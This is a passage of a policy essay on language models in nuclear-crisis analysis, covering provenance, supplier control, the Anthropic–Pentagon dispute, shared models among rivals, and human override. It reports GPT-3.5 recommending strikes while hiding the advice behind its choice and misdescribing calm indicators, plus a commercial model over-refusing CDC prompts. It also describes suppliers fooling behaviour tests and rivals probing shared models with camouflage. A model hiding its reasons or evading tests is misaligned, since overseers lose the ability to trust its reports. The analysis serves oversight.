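Circular reporting occurs when several summaries repeat one claim, making it look independently confirmed. In one invented case, this led a briefing officer to present trucks at a depot as confirmed missile activity.

1. A villager tells A's foreign intelligence service that missile transporters drove past at three in the morning. What he saw in the dark were logging trucks. The service issues a report marked "single source, unconfirmed".
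2. An ally receives the report under a sharing agreement and puts the claim in its daily bulletin. To protect the villager it cites only "sensitive reporting", and the warning that nobody has confirmed the claim drops out.
3. A's military intelligence staff receive the bulletin and use a language model to condense it. Their summary mentions "signs of missile dispersal" and goes out under their own letterhead.
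4. A second model drafts A's posture assessment. It finds the original report, the bulletin and the summary, and writes that foreign intelligence, an ally and military intelligence all point to dispersal.

Every document is genuine and nobody has lied, but A's staff have one report and believe they have three. Suppose that B disperses its launchers on 10 days a year, and that a source like the villager reports a dispersal on 90 per cent of the days when there is one and 5 per cent of the days when there isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of a dispersal by 18 (0.9 ÷ 0.05). The odds start at 10 to 355, a probability of about 3 per cent. One report raises the probability to about 34 per cent, while three independent reports would raise it to more than 99 per cent.

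A lineage record would expose the error. It gives each document an identifier and lists those of its sources. Software follows these links back from the posture assessment to the summary, the bulletin, the original report and finally the villager. It finds only one origin, so it restores the words "single source, unconfirmed". Staff can then use a satellite to check the road before anyone changes the assessment. Comparing the documents' wording might have missed the link, since each office had rewritten the claim.

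The method works only if every office takes part. If the ally removes the identifier to protect the villager, no one can trace the report back past the bulletin. The ally could instead pass on a code that shows when two reports share a source without revealing who the source is. A newspaper story has no identifier, so it is safest to treat it as adding nothing until someone establishes where the journalist got it. Claims that a model produces from its training also have no identifier, which is a good reason to require the model to work from retrieved documents. Even reports with separate origins can all be wrong at once, as sensors can when they share a cause of error.

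### What the controls can prove

Several controls are available, and each proves something fairly narrow.

| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data | Who issued the data, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer was right or honest |
| Lineage log | Which documents share an origin, and who altered them | Anything that happened outside the log |
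| Dataset documentation | What the developer claims to have collected and filtered | Whether the account is complete |
| Weight checksum | That the model in use is the one that testers approved | Whether it was sound when they approved it |
| Held-out test set | How often the model errs on cases like those in the test | Backdoors, and questions with no known answer |

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic checksums, called hashes, for datasets, and the same method works for a model's weights. Changing even one weight out of billions produces a different hash. But calculating the hash requires the file, so a ministry that uses a model through a company's servers has to trust the company that the weights haven't changed.

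The agencies recommend keeping logs in a signed, append-only database so that no single person can change past entries unnoticed. They want developers of large models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate provides limited assurance, because a developer who never checked the data would know of no compromised material and could sign honestly.

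A held-out test uses examples that the developer kept out of the training data. If the training data is secret, outside testers can't rule out that it included a public test. If it did, the model may be repeating answers it has already seen. A state can avoid this problem by testing with pictures of its own launchers, provided the pictures have never left its networks. No such test exists for predicting a nuclear attack. An ordinary test is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the testers happen to create the conditions that trigger it.

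### From provenance to national control

Provenance is also an argument for states to keep foreign models out of nuclear work, because nobody can verify those models' sources, and a source that nobody can verify must not shape a nuclear judgement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is also true of most domestic models. An American ministry can't inspect the training data of a typical American commercial model, and Waight and colleagues found phrases from Chinese state media in models from two American companies. If the ministry applied the first premise consistently, it would have to exclude such domestic models too. A foreign developer who used an open dataset and published every filtering step would offer a better record than a domestic company that disclosed nothing, though the ministry might still have to repeat the training to confirm that the record was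 true.

A government can demand records from its own companies, send inspectors and prosecute anyone who lies, but it can do none of this to a company in a rival state. That is a good reason to prefer a domestic supplier, as long as the government uses these powers. But the power to demand a record doesn't help if nobody made one, and a domestic company that trained its model on a web crawl may not know who wrote most of the pages. A rival government could also make its companies shape a model deliberately, but that risk is separate from whether a user can check where the training data came from.

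The first premise is too strict. Intelligence services routinely use sources they can't fully verify, and they give them less weight until something else confirms them. By the same rule, a model with an unknown training history could pick out possible launchers in a photograph, which an analyst can check, but its assessment of a rival's intentions should carry little weight. Under this version of the premise, restrictions would depend on the task, and they would apply equally to domestic and foreign models with unknown histories.

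Training a model at home on text in the national language, as some states want to do, could make one of these problems worse. The audit by Waight and colleagues covered 37 countries, including India, Israel and Pakistan, and found that models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This is a correlation in American models, but a national model trained mostly on local text would probably absorb more of the official line. RYaN's officers abroad sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for. A leader who asks a national model whether a rival is preparing to attack may likewise get his own government's claims back and mistake them for an independent assessment.

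## External models and what their suppliers can see, change or withhold

A model is external if someone outside the state body that uses it controls its weights, hosting or updates. It is opaque if its users can't tell why it gave an answer or what data its developer trained it on. People often confuse the two, but a model can be one without the other. Secret training data is a weak reason to treat foreign models differently from domestic ones, because domestic developers usually keep theirs secret too. A stronger reason is that suppliers keep powers over models already in use.

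| | Opaque | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| External | A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers | A rule-based tracking program that an ally hosts, with published rules |
| Not external | A language model that a ministry has downloaded and runs itself | A rule-based program that the ministry wrote |

Neither definition depends on nationality. If an Indian ministry copies the weights of a Chinese model onto its own computers, the model isn't external to the ministry, though staff still can't explain why it gives the answers it does. An American company's chatbot is external to the Pentagon if it runs on the company's servers.

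Holding the weights makes testing easier, because staff can question the model as often as they like and nobody can swap it for another. But the weights are billions of numbers, and inspecting them doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. When Anthropic sued the US government, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Opacity is therefore a reason for caution with every large model. With an external model, a supplier may also be able to see the queries, change the model or withhold it.

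### What a query gives away

Suppose state A rents a language model from a company in state C, and a separate cloud firm, also from C, runs the model on its computers. On a Tuesday night, an analyst in A's defence ministry asks the model about B, a nuclear-armed rival with 40 mobile launchers. She writes that A has located 31 of them since Sunday and that 12 of those have moved north. She asks for a summary of the pattern and three possible responses for a 6 a.m. cabinet meeting, taking into account that a coastal radar is out of service until Friday and a submarine is in refit.

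Anyone who reads this query learns that:

- A is afraid of what B may do this week;
- A can't find nine of B's launchers;
- A's radar cover has a gap until Friday;
- one of A's submarines can't go to sea;
- A's ministers will meet at six, probably with the model's three options in front of them.

B would be especially interested in the nine launchers, because it would know which of its hiding places worked.

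The company that supplies the model may be able to read both the query and the answer. Encryption protects the query on its way to the cloud firm, but with ordinary hosting the computer has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the firm's administrators may also be able to read it. Even without reading the queries, the firm can see which account is active, when and how much. A jump from the usual 200 queries a night to 3,000 would suggest that something had alarmed the ministry. The KGB had its officers watch the White House parking lot for similar signs of alarm.

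A supplier's home government may be able to demand the data the supplier holds for a foreign state. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored anywhere, and that China's National Intelligence Law makes Chinese firms cooperate with the security services. A state can't solve this by insisting on servers on its own soil if an American company runs them.

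An analyst could leave out sensitive details, such as information about a radar, but the model's answer then can't allow for them. Moving the model onto a network the supplier can't reach is more effective, and the Pentagon did this with Claude. Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence that it can't view the Pentagon's prompts, and the government didn't rebut it. The version for national-security users scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't access the scores. How much a supplier can see of the queries therefore depends more on who hosts the model than on who built it.

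### Changes that users don't notice

A company that hosts a model can replace it, add a filter or rewrite its standing instructions while users still see the same name. Suppose a ministry spends March testing how well a model summarises reports on a rival's forces. In April the supplier adds a safety rule to stop the model from helping anyone plan a nuclear attack, so the March results no longer describe the model in use. Staff will notice if the model now refuses a request, but they are less likely to notice if it leaves the rival's nuclear options out of a summary or writes "possible" where it used to write "likely".

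Staff can look for such changes by putting the same questions to the model every week. Suppose the old version recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 10 per cent of answers and the new one does so in 15 per cent, which is about the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Staff would need about 700 answers from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A computer can collect those in an afternoon. Choosing questions that test whatever has changed is harder. A dishonest supplier that can see the queries could also recognise the test and send those questions to the old version.

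Gupta worries that a supplier, perhaps under pressure from its government, could deliberately slow the service down, make it less accurate or substitute an older model, and then deny having done so. She calls this a "soft kill switch" but gives no example of it happening. In posture analysis, a slower answer would do little harm, but lower accuracy could go unnoticed for a long time because staff have few known answers to check the model's output against.

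A fixed copy of the weights prevents the supplier from changing the model unannounced. According to the evidence in the California case, the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems are static, and Anthropic can't alter them or shut them down. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it. But a fixed model becomes outdated. It will have no information about a missile that a rival introduced last month unless staff supply the documents, and it keeps any flaw that the supplier has since corrected. The ministry will still have to accept changes eventually, but it can test them first and choose when to adopt them.

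### Losing the tool

A supplier can withhold a model by training it to refuse certain requests, limiting its use by contract or suspending the service. The supplier's government can withhold it through export rules or a direct order.

Some refusals are unintended. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nuclear planners could have similar trouble, because some of their questions resemble those that safety training is meant to block. The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark almost never refused, but the questions were about policy, not the technical details of weapons.

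Other suppliers have deliberately withheld services. Gupta recounts that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite network there. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for several days while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. In 2026, at the White House's request, the imaging company Planet Labs stopped releasing pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone, except case by case.

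None of these four services was a language model for nuclear work, but all were withheld because of a war or the customer's conduct in one. A customer is most likely to lose a service like this when it is fighting or about to fight, which is also when it needs the service most. A supplier's usual reliability is therefore a poor guide, because it is reassuring only if outages fall at random. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and if those hours were random, it would be very unlikely to fail during a particular ten-minute emergency.

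### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute of this kind is between Anthropic, an American company, and its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but not posture analysis.

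In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

#### The missile question

During the talks, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research, questioned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's ban on autonomous weapons. Michael asked whether the ban would hinder Claude if missiles were heading for the United States and it could help to stop them.

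Accounts conflict over what Amodei told the Pentagon about responding to a missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December and describes the missiles as hypersonic. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* places the meeting in January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that article, a defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every draft of the contract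 it proposed had allowed missile defence.

Michael has given two accounts of the talks. On a podcast in March, he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said Anthropic had replied, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Later that month, he told the California court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception.

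Both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence. They disagree about whether the exception would be written into the contract or would require a phone call during the attack. With 90 seconds to act, having to call would be little better than a refusal. The written record favours Anthropic. It includes the two sides' emails and draft contract terms, and Lin found nothing in it to show that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, though that doesn't settle what Amodei said aloud in December.

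It is also unclear what a language model would do during those 90 seconds. Michael argued that a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, but he didn't explain how Claude would help. The scenario also involved shooting down missiles, not launching them. A senior defence official told reporters that Pentagon policy was still to keep a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons.

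#### Each side's reasons

Michael mainly objected to having exceptions at all. He said he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, so he couldn't negotiate each use in advance. He also wanted a supplier that wouldn't "wig out in the middle" of an operation. Pentagon officials added that the law already limits what they may do, and that the government, not a company, should decide how the country fights.

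In January, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military was using Claude, about the model's part in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, which made officials there more suspicious of Anthropic. The company denied expressing any concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that it didn't object.

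Anthropic argued that it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. It considered current models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and said surveillance law doesn't account for what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Shanahan, despite having run Project Maven for the Pentagon, called the company's red lines "reasonable". He also thought language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

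The Pentagon weakened its case by saying it had no interest in either forbidden use, though Michael's own examples included a laser that shoots down drones by itself. Still, a customer can reasonably refuse to sign away a use it isn't planning now. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's failures is a good reason to limit the models it has tested, but a weaker reason for limits in a contract that may outlast several generations of models, unless the company agrees to review those limits.

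#### The sanctions and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He rejected the terms on 26 February.

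The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The order also reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency that looks after American warheads, which told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The US government, not the supplier, made them stop, because of a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

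Officials didn't always act as if the company were dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei by email that, on the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August Lin struck down one, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that the law concerned sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the government did have to show it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope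 Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The rulings disagree mainly about what counts as a risk, and less about how Claude works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that by the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was itself a way of manipulating it, even if Anthropic did so "with noble intentions".

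Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed similar rulings before. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. On 20 November Michael said the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

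Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or switch it off. It had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was only a contract. The company could still refuse to sign new terms, train its models to decline some tasks and decide what the next version would be like. A domestic supplier can therefore block some uses of its models, even on classified government computers.

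That veto was fairly weak against the Pentagon, which could punish the company and had other suppliers. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by March. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. A foreign defence ministry could also look for another supplier, but it couldn't threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act.

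### The argument against external models

The case for keeping external models out of nuclear work can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls a model's weights, hosting or updates can see the queries, change the answers or withhold the tool.
2. In a crisis that party, or its government, may want something different from what the user wants.
3. In nuclear work, a leaked query, an altered assessment or a missing tool could do enormous harm.
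4. The user can't reliably prevent this, or detect it in time.
5. A nuclear-armed state should therefore not use external models for work that feeds nuclear decisions.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute takes the Pentagon's side in the dispute, arguing that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. The institute was writing about a domestic company, but its argument applies more strongly to a foreign vendor, over which the user has less power.

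The best reply to the first premise is that the supplier's powers depend on how the model is deployed, which a state can change. If the state puts a fixed copy of the weights on its own isolated computers, the supplier can't see the queries, change the copy or switch it off. Such a model is barely external, even if foreigners built it. The supplier keeps some influence through the original training, which may include refusals and biases, and by deciding whether to sell the next version. These limits matter, but they take effect slowly, and the state can test for some of them before it relies on the model.

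Britain's use of American-made Trident missiles is a better argument for running an American model on British computers than for sending British queries to American ones. The two countries have shared nuclear weapons technology since 1958, but a missile already aboard a British submarine would still work on the day Washington withdrew its support, and it gives Washington no information about the prime minister's concerns. A model on American servers could stop within seconds, and it would receive every question that British staff asked.

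Even a close ally has its own interests in a crisis. If it learned from a partner's queries that the partner was considering a nuclear threat, it might press the partner to hold back, or withdraw the model to make the threat harder to carry out. No state would knowingly give an ally this power over its deterrent, though outsiders might well welcome the ally's intervention.

How much a supplier can learn from queries depends on the task, and even a low-risk use of AI can reveal sensitive information. For example, a supplier that sees a predictive maintenance query about a failing pump at a radar station can infer when the radar may be out of action. A wargame about an imaginary country may reveal almost nothing, even though it would be risky to base policy on it. A ministry should therefore assess the harm from a leak separately from the harm from a wrong answer.

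Contracts are the usual answer to the fourth premise. Gupta wants them to forbid suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict and to require suppliers to disclose any important change to a model. These terms would help with a company that wanted to keep its customers, and disclosure would tell staff when to repeat their tests. But courts usually award compensation long after a crisis, and a contract with a company doesn't bind its government. For example, a contract with Planet Labs would have been little use to a customer who needed images of Iran after the White House asked the company to withhold them.

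A state could also rent models from two suppliers in different countries. If one withdrew, staff could switch to the other, and they could compare the two models' answers to look for unannounced changes. But if staff send every question to both, twice as many companies and governments may learn what the state fears.

A state has good reason not to send sensitive nuclear queries to computers that someone else controls, or to depend on a model that someone else can alter or cut off. Both reasons also apply to a domestic company's servers, though a government has more legal power over those. Neither reason justifies a ban on all foreign models, because neither applies to a model that the state holds, tests and runs itself. The main remaining doubt about such a model is how it was trained.

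### Rivals with the same model

A state that runs a model on its own infrastructure may still be using the same model as a rival. Many of the strongest open models are free to download, so the defence ministries of two rival states could adopt the same one without telling each other.

If two rival states, A and B, used the same external model, they would share its errors. Suppose they hold exercises at the same time, and each side's model has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking the other's exercise for preparations to attack. If the models are different and their errors are independent, both sides will make the mistake once in 10,000 such occasions. If they use the same model and its errors coincide perfectly, that rises to once in 100. The real figure for a shared model would be somewhere in between, because the two sides would be using it to analyse different forces. A double mistake is especially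 dangerous because each side would take precautions that the other would see as proof that its model was right.

If A knows which open model B uses to find launchers, it can also download a copy and secretly test camouflage on it. Suppose each pattern has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the model. After 10,000 attempts, A is almost certain to have found at least one that works, and B may see it for the first time in a war. B can make this harder by training its copy further on secret images, though tricks that fool one model often fool closely related models. A state that downloads an open model to escape a supplier's control therefore has to accept that rivals can practise on the same model.

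A could also use its copy to predict B's decisions. It could describe a planned troop movement from B's point of view, ask the model for advice a thousand times and count how often it recommended a nuclear threat. A might then drop a plan that would frighten B. It might also learn how far it could push before B's staff were likely to receive alarming advice. In either case, A would be predicting only what B's model recommends, and B's leaders may ignore that advice.

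Gupta imagines a border conflict between two rival states that rent from the same cloud company, whose board could affect the outcome by deciding whom to serve. No international rule requires the company to treat both sides alike or give notice before cutting one off. If it could read their queries, it might also discover that each government was asking how to survive an attack that the other showed no sign of planning. Its duty of confidentiality to each customer would probably prevent it from telling either government.

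## Override and human control

A state that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers does not have to worry that a supplier will alter the model or cut off access, but its officials may still find it hard to refuse the model's advice. Override is the practical power of the responsible officials to reject a model's output, stop the model and carry on without it.

### Rejecting, stopping and carrying on

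Suppose a model in a defence ministry sorts 50,000 satellite images a night and estimates each morning how likely a rival is to attack. There are three tests of whether the ministry has override:

- Can the responsible person reject the output? The head of assessments can if she may send the minister a different estimate on her own authority.
- Can operators stop the model? They can if they are able to take its results off every screen, including those in other offices, without asking the contractor that installed it.
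- Can the work continue without it? Ten analysts who each read 100 images a night would cover 1,000, or 2 per cent of the total, so they would need a current list of the places that matter most.

A ministry that can't operate without the model will struggle to reject or stop it. If the ministry has dismissed its image analysts, the head of assessments will hesitate to switch off even a model she distrusts, because she has nothing to replace it. A supplier's power to withhold the model doesn't count as override, since the supplier isn't responsible for the decision.

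Analysts must also be able to override the model when it reports no threat. For example, an analyst who notices launchers leaving their garrison must be able to raise the alarm even if the model rates the day as normal.

Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), the phrase has historically meant that people check the information from command systems, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. But it can also describe a person who approves whatever appears on the screen without checking it.

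Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was dead, had a human in the loop. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that, once activated, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official could presumably have refused to launch. But his evidence of an attack would have come from the machine, and with the link down he could not have consulted the leadership.

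An approval record does not show whether an officer would override a faulty output. An officer who has approved 500 outputs out of 500 may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading the outputs. Supervisors can test this by planting errors and counting how many the officer catches, though only in exercises on a separate network, to avoid another false alarm like the American one of 1979.

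### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Most public commitments concern a human in the loop or human control, and they differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Commitment | Made by | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision |
| Policy statements, 2022 | Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions |
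| Presidents' understanding, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Annual defence act, December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decision |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| Statement at the UN, October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

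Without the word "informing", a government could keep its promise of human control even if a model wrote every assessment and option that a leader saw, as long as the leader made the choice. The understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only that choice. The US defence act is narrow in another way. It sets a national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, so it covers only what happens after the president has decided.

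The American, British and French wording from 2022 covers assessments and options, but only "critical" ones, and none of the three governments has published a list of these. A briefing on an incoming attack is presumably critical, but a model that sorts images overnight may not seem so, even if it discards the only image that would have changed the briefing. The Arms Control Association says the American wording gives too little detail on how to implement it and misses some of the ways decision-support software could lead to nuclear war.

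A nuclear crisis could begin with a decision about conventional forces. Some countries use the same command posts and communications for conventional and nuclear forces. If planning software recommends a conventional strike on such a post without identifying its nuclear role, the enemy may take the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. People could approve every step, but pledges about nuclear decisions would not apply because nobody on the attacking side would think they were making one.

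How many states have made a pledge depends on what counts as one. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia but not Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz name the United States, China, Britain and France, and say that Russia has made no such commitment. Either the two counts use different standards or one of them is wrong about Russia. India's position is clearer, since The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* quotes India's delegate telling a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

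The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers more than any of the national pledges, but it is not binding. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other countries voluntarily how they are doing it.

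An Assembly committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that the nuclear-weapon states all opposed it or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

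The governments that promise human control but did not vote for the resolution may have disliked other parts of its text, including its opening claim that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees against their use. The American delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Whatever their reasons, the vote shows that these states would rather define human control for themselves. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limited effect to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

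The Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda again. By then some specialists wanted more than another statement of principle. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

### Do people reject a wrong warning?

A promise of human control means little if the human usually agrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it in aviation, health care, industrial control and military command, but there is much less evidence on nuclear warning.

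The experiment closest to the nuclear case comes from an undergraduate thesis, which its author summarised in an online forum post. It isn't a peer-reviewed paper, so its results need more caution than those of the other experiments here. The experiment imitates the position of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

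The 113 participants each faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In every crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that the researcher had written but presented as the output of a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

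In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those who had no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

Those percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, in which 11, 3 and 4 people launched. The result that reliable AI more than tripled the rate of nuclear strikes therefore depends on about eight extra people launching. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to almost 12, so the true effect could be anything from a 10 per cent increase to an almost twelvefold rate.

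This also may not have been automation bias. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and participants might have deferred to one just as readily. But they had less reason to defer than a real official would, because they knew the AI's assessment drew on the same 25 indicators they could see, so hidden information couldn't explain the disagreement. A real system may use thousands of inputs that the official never sees, and trusting it over one's own impression can then be reasonable.

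About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. Trained officers might check more carefully, especially with real lives at stake. But they would also be under far more stress, and they might have seen the system be right for years instead of four times in a row.

The experiment also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the advice in its explanation and described the calm indicators as alarming. Both models are long out of date, and ten runs is a small sample. Still, a ministry that plans to have one model check another would be wise to get the second model's answer before showing it the first's.

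Horowitz has also studied automation bias on a much larger scale, in a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries that he and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If that holds for officials, a short introductory course on AI might make them worse at spotting its mistakes. But the experiment didn't test nuclear decisions, and the participants were members of the public with much less to lose than an officer on duty.

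### What makes rejection possible

In the thesis experiment, participants had about four seconds per indicator. An official with ten minutes and 3,000 indicators has a fifth of a second for each, so she cannot check them all. She needs to know which few affected the estimate most. Asking a language model for its reasons is risky, as GPT-3.5's explanations showed. It is better to remove a report, run the model again and see how far the estimate falls. If removing one intercepted message lowers the estimate from 40 to 8 per cent, the official knows to check that message.

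The Arms Control Association proposes a "firebreak" between the systems that warn of an attack and those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This would stop a software fault from spreading directly between them. But a person who only copies what the warning system displays adds very little protection. The firebreak works much better if that person has other evidence, such as a raw satellite picture or a call to a radar station, and forms a judgement before seeing the model's output.

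The thesis suggests that officials can be trained cheaply by letting them see the system fail. Seeing one failure brought the launch rate back to about the level of the group without AI. However, the final crisis tested only a false warning, so it could not distinguish people who had learned to check the AI from people who had simply stopped listening to it. A ministry should test its officers on true warnings as well. If an officer rejects 18 of 20 false warnings but also 15 of 20 true ones, she has mostly learned to distrust the AI.

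The authority to override an estimate depends partly on rank. A junior analyst who doubts an estimate may have to persuade the official who bought the system, perhaps in the middle of the night. It helps if the ministry names one officer on each shift who can withhold or relabel an estimate without permission, and if everyone knows who that officer is.

Officers risk more blame for rejecting a real warning than for passing on a false one, and this is hard to fix. If an officer rejects a warning and an attack follows, an inquiry will find that she rejected a correct warning. If she passes on a false one, she can say that she followed the system. So she may pass on a warning that she thinks is almost certainly false. The KGB officers in London who sent Moscow alarming reports they didn't believe were in a similar position. A ministry can reduce this imbalance in blame by asking officers to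 give reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one, and by judging either decision on what they knew at the time. It can't remove the imbalance, because nobody wants to be the person who ignored a nuclear attack.

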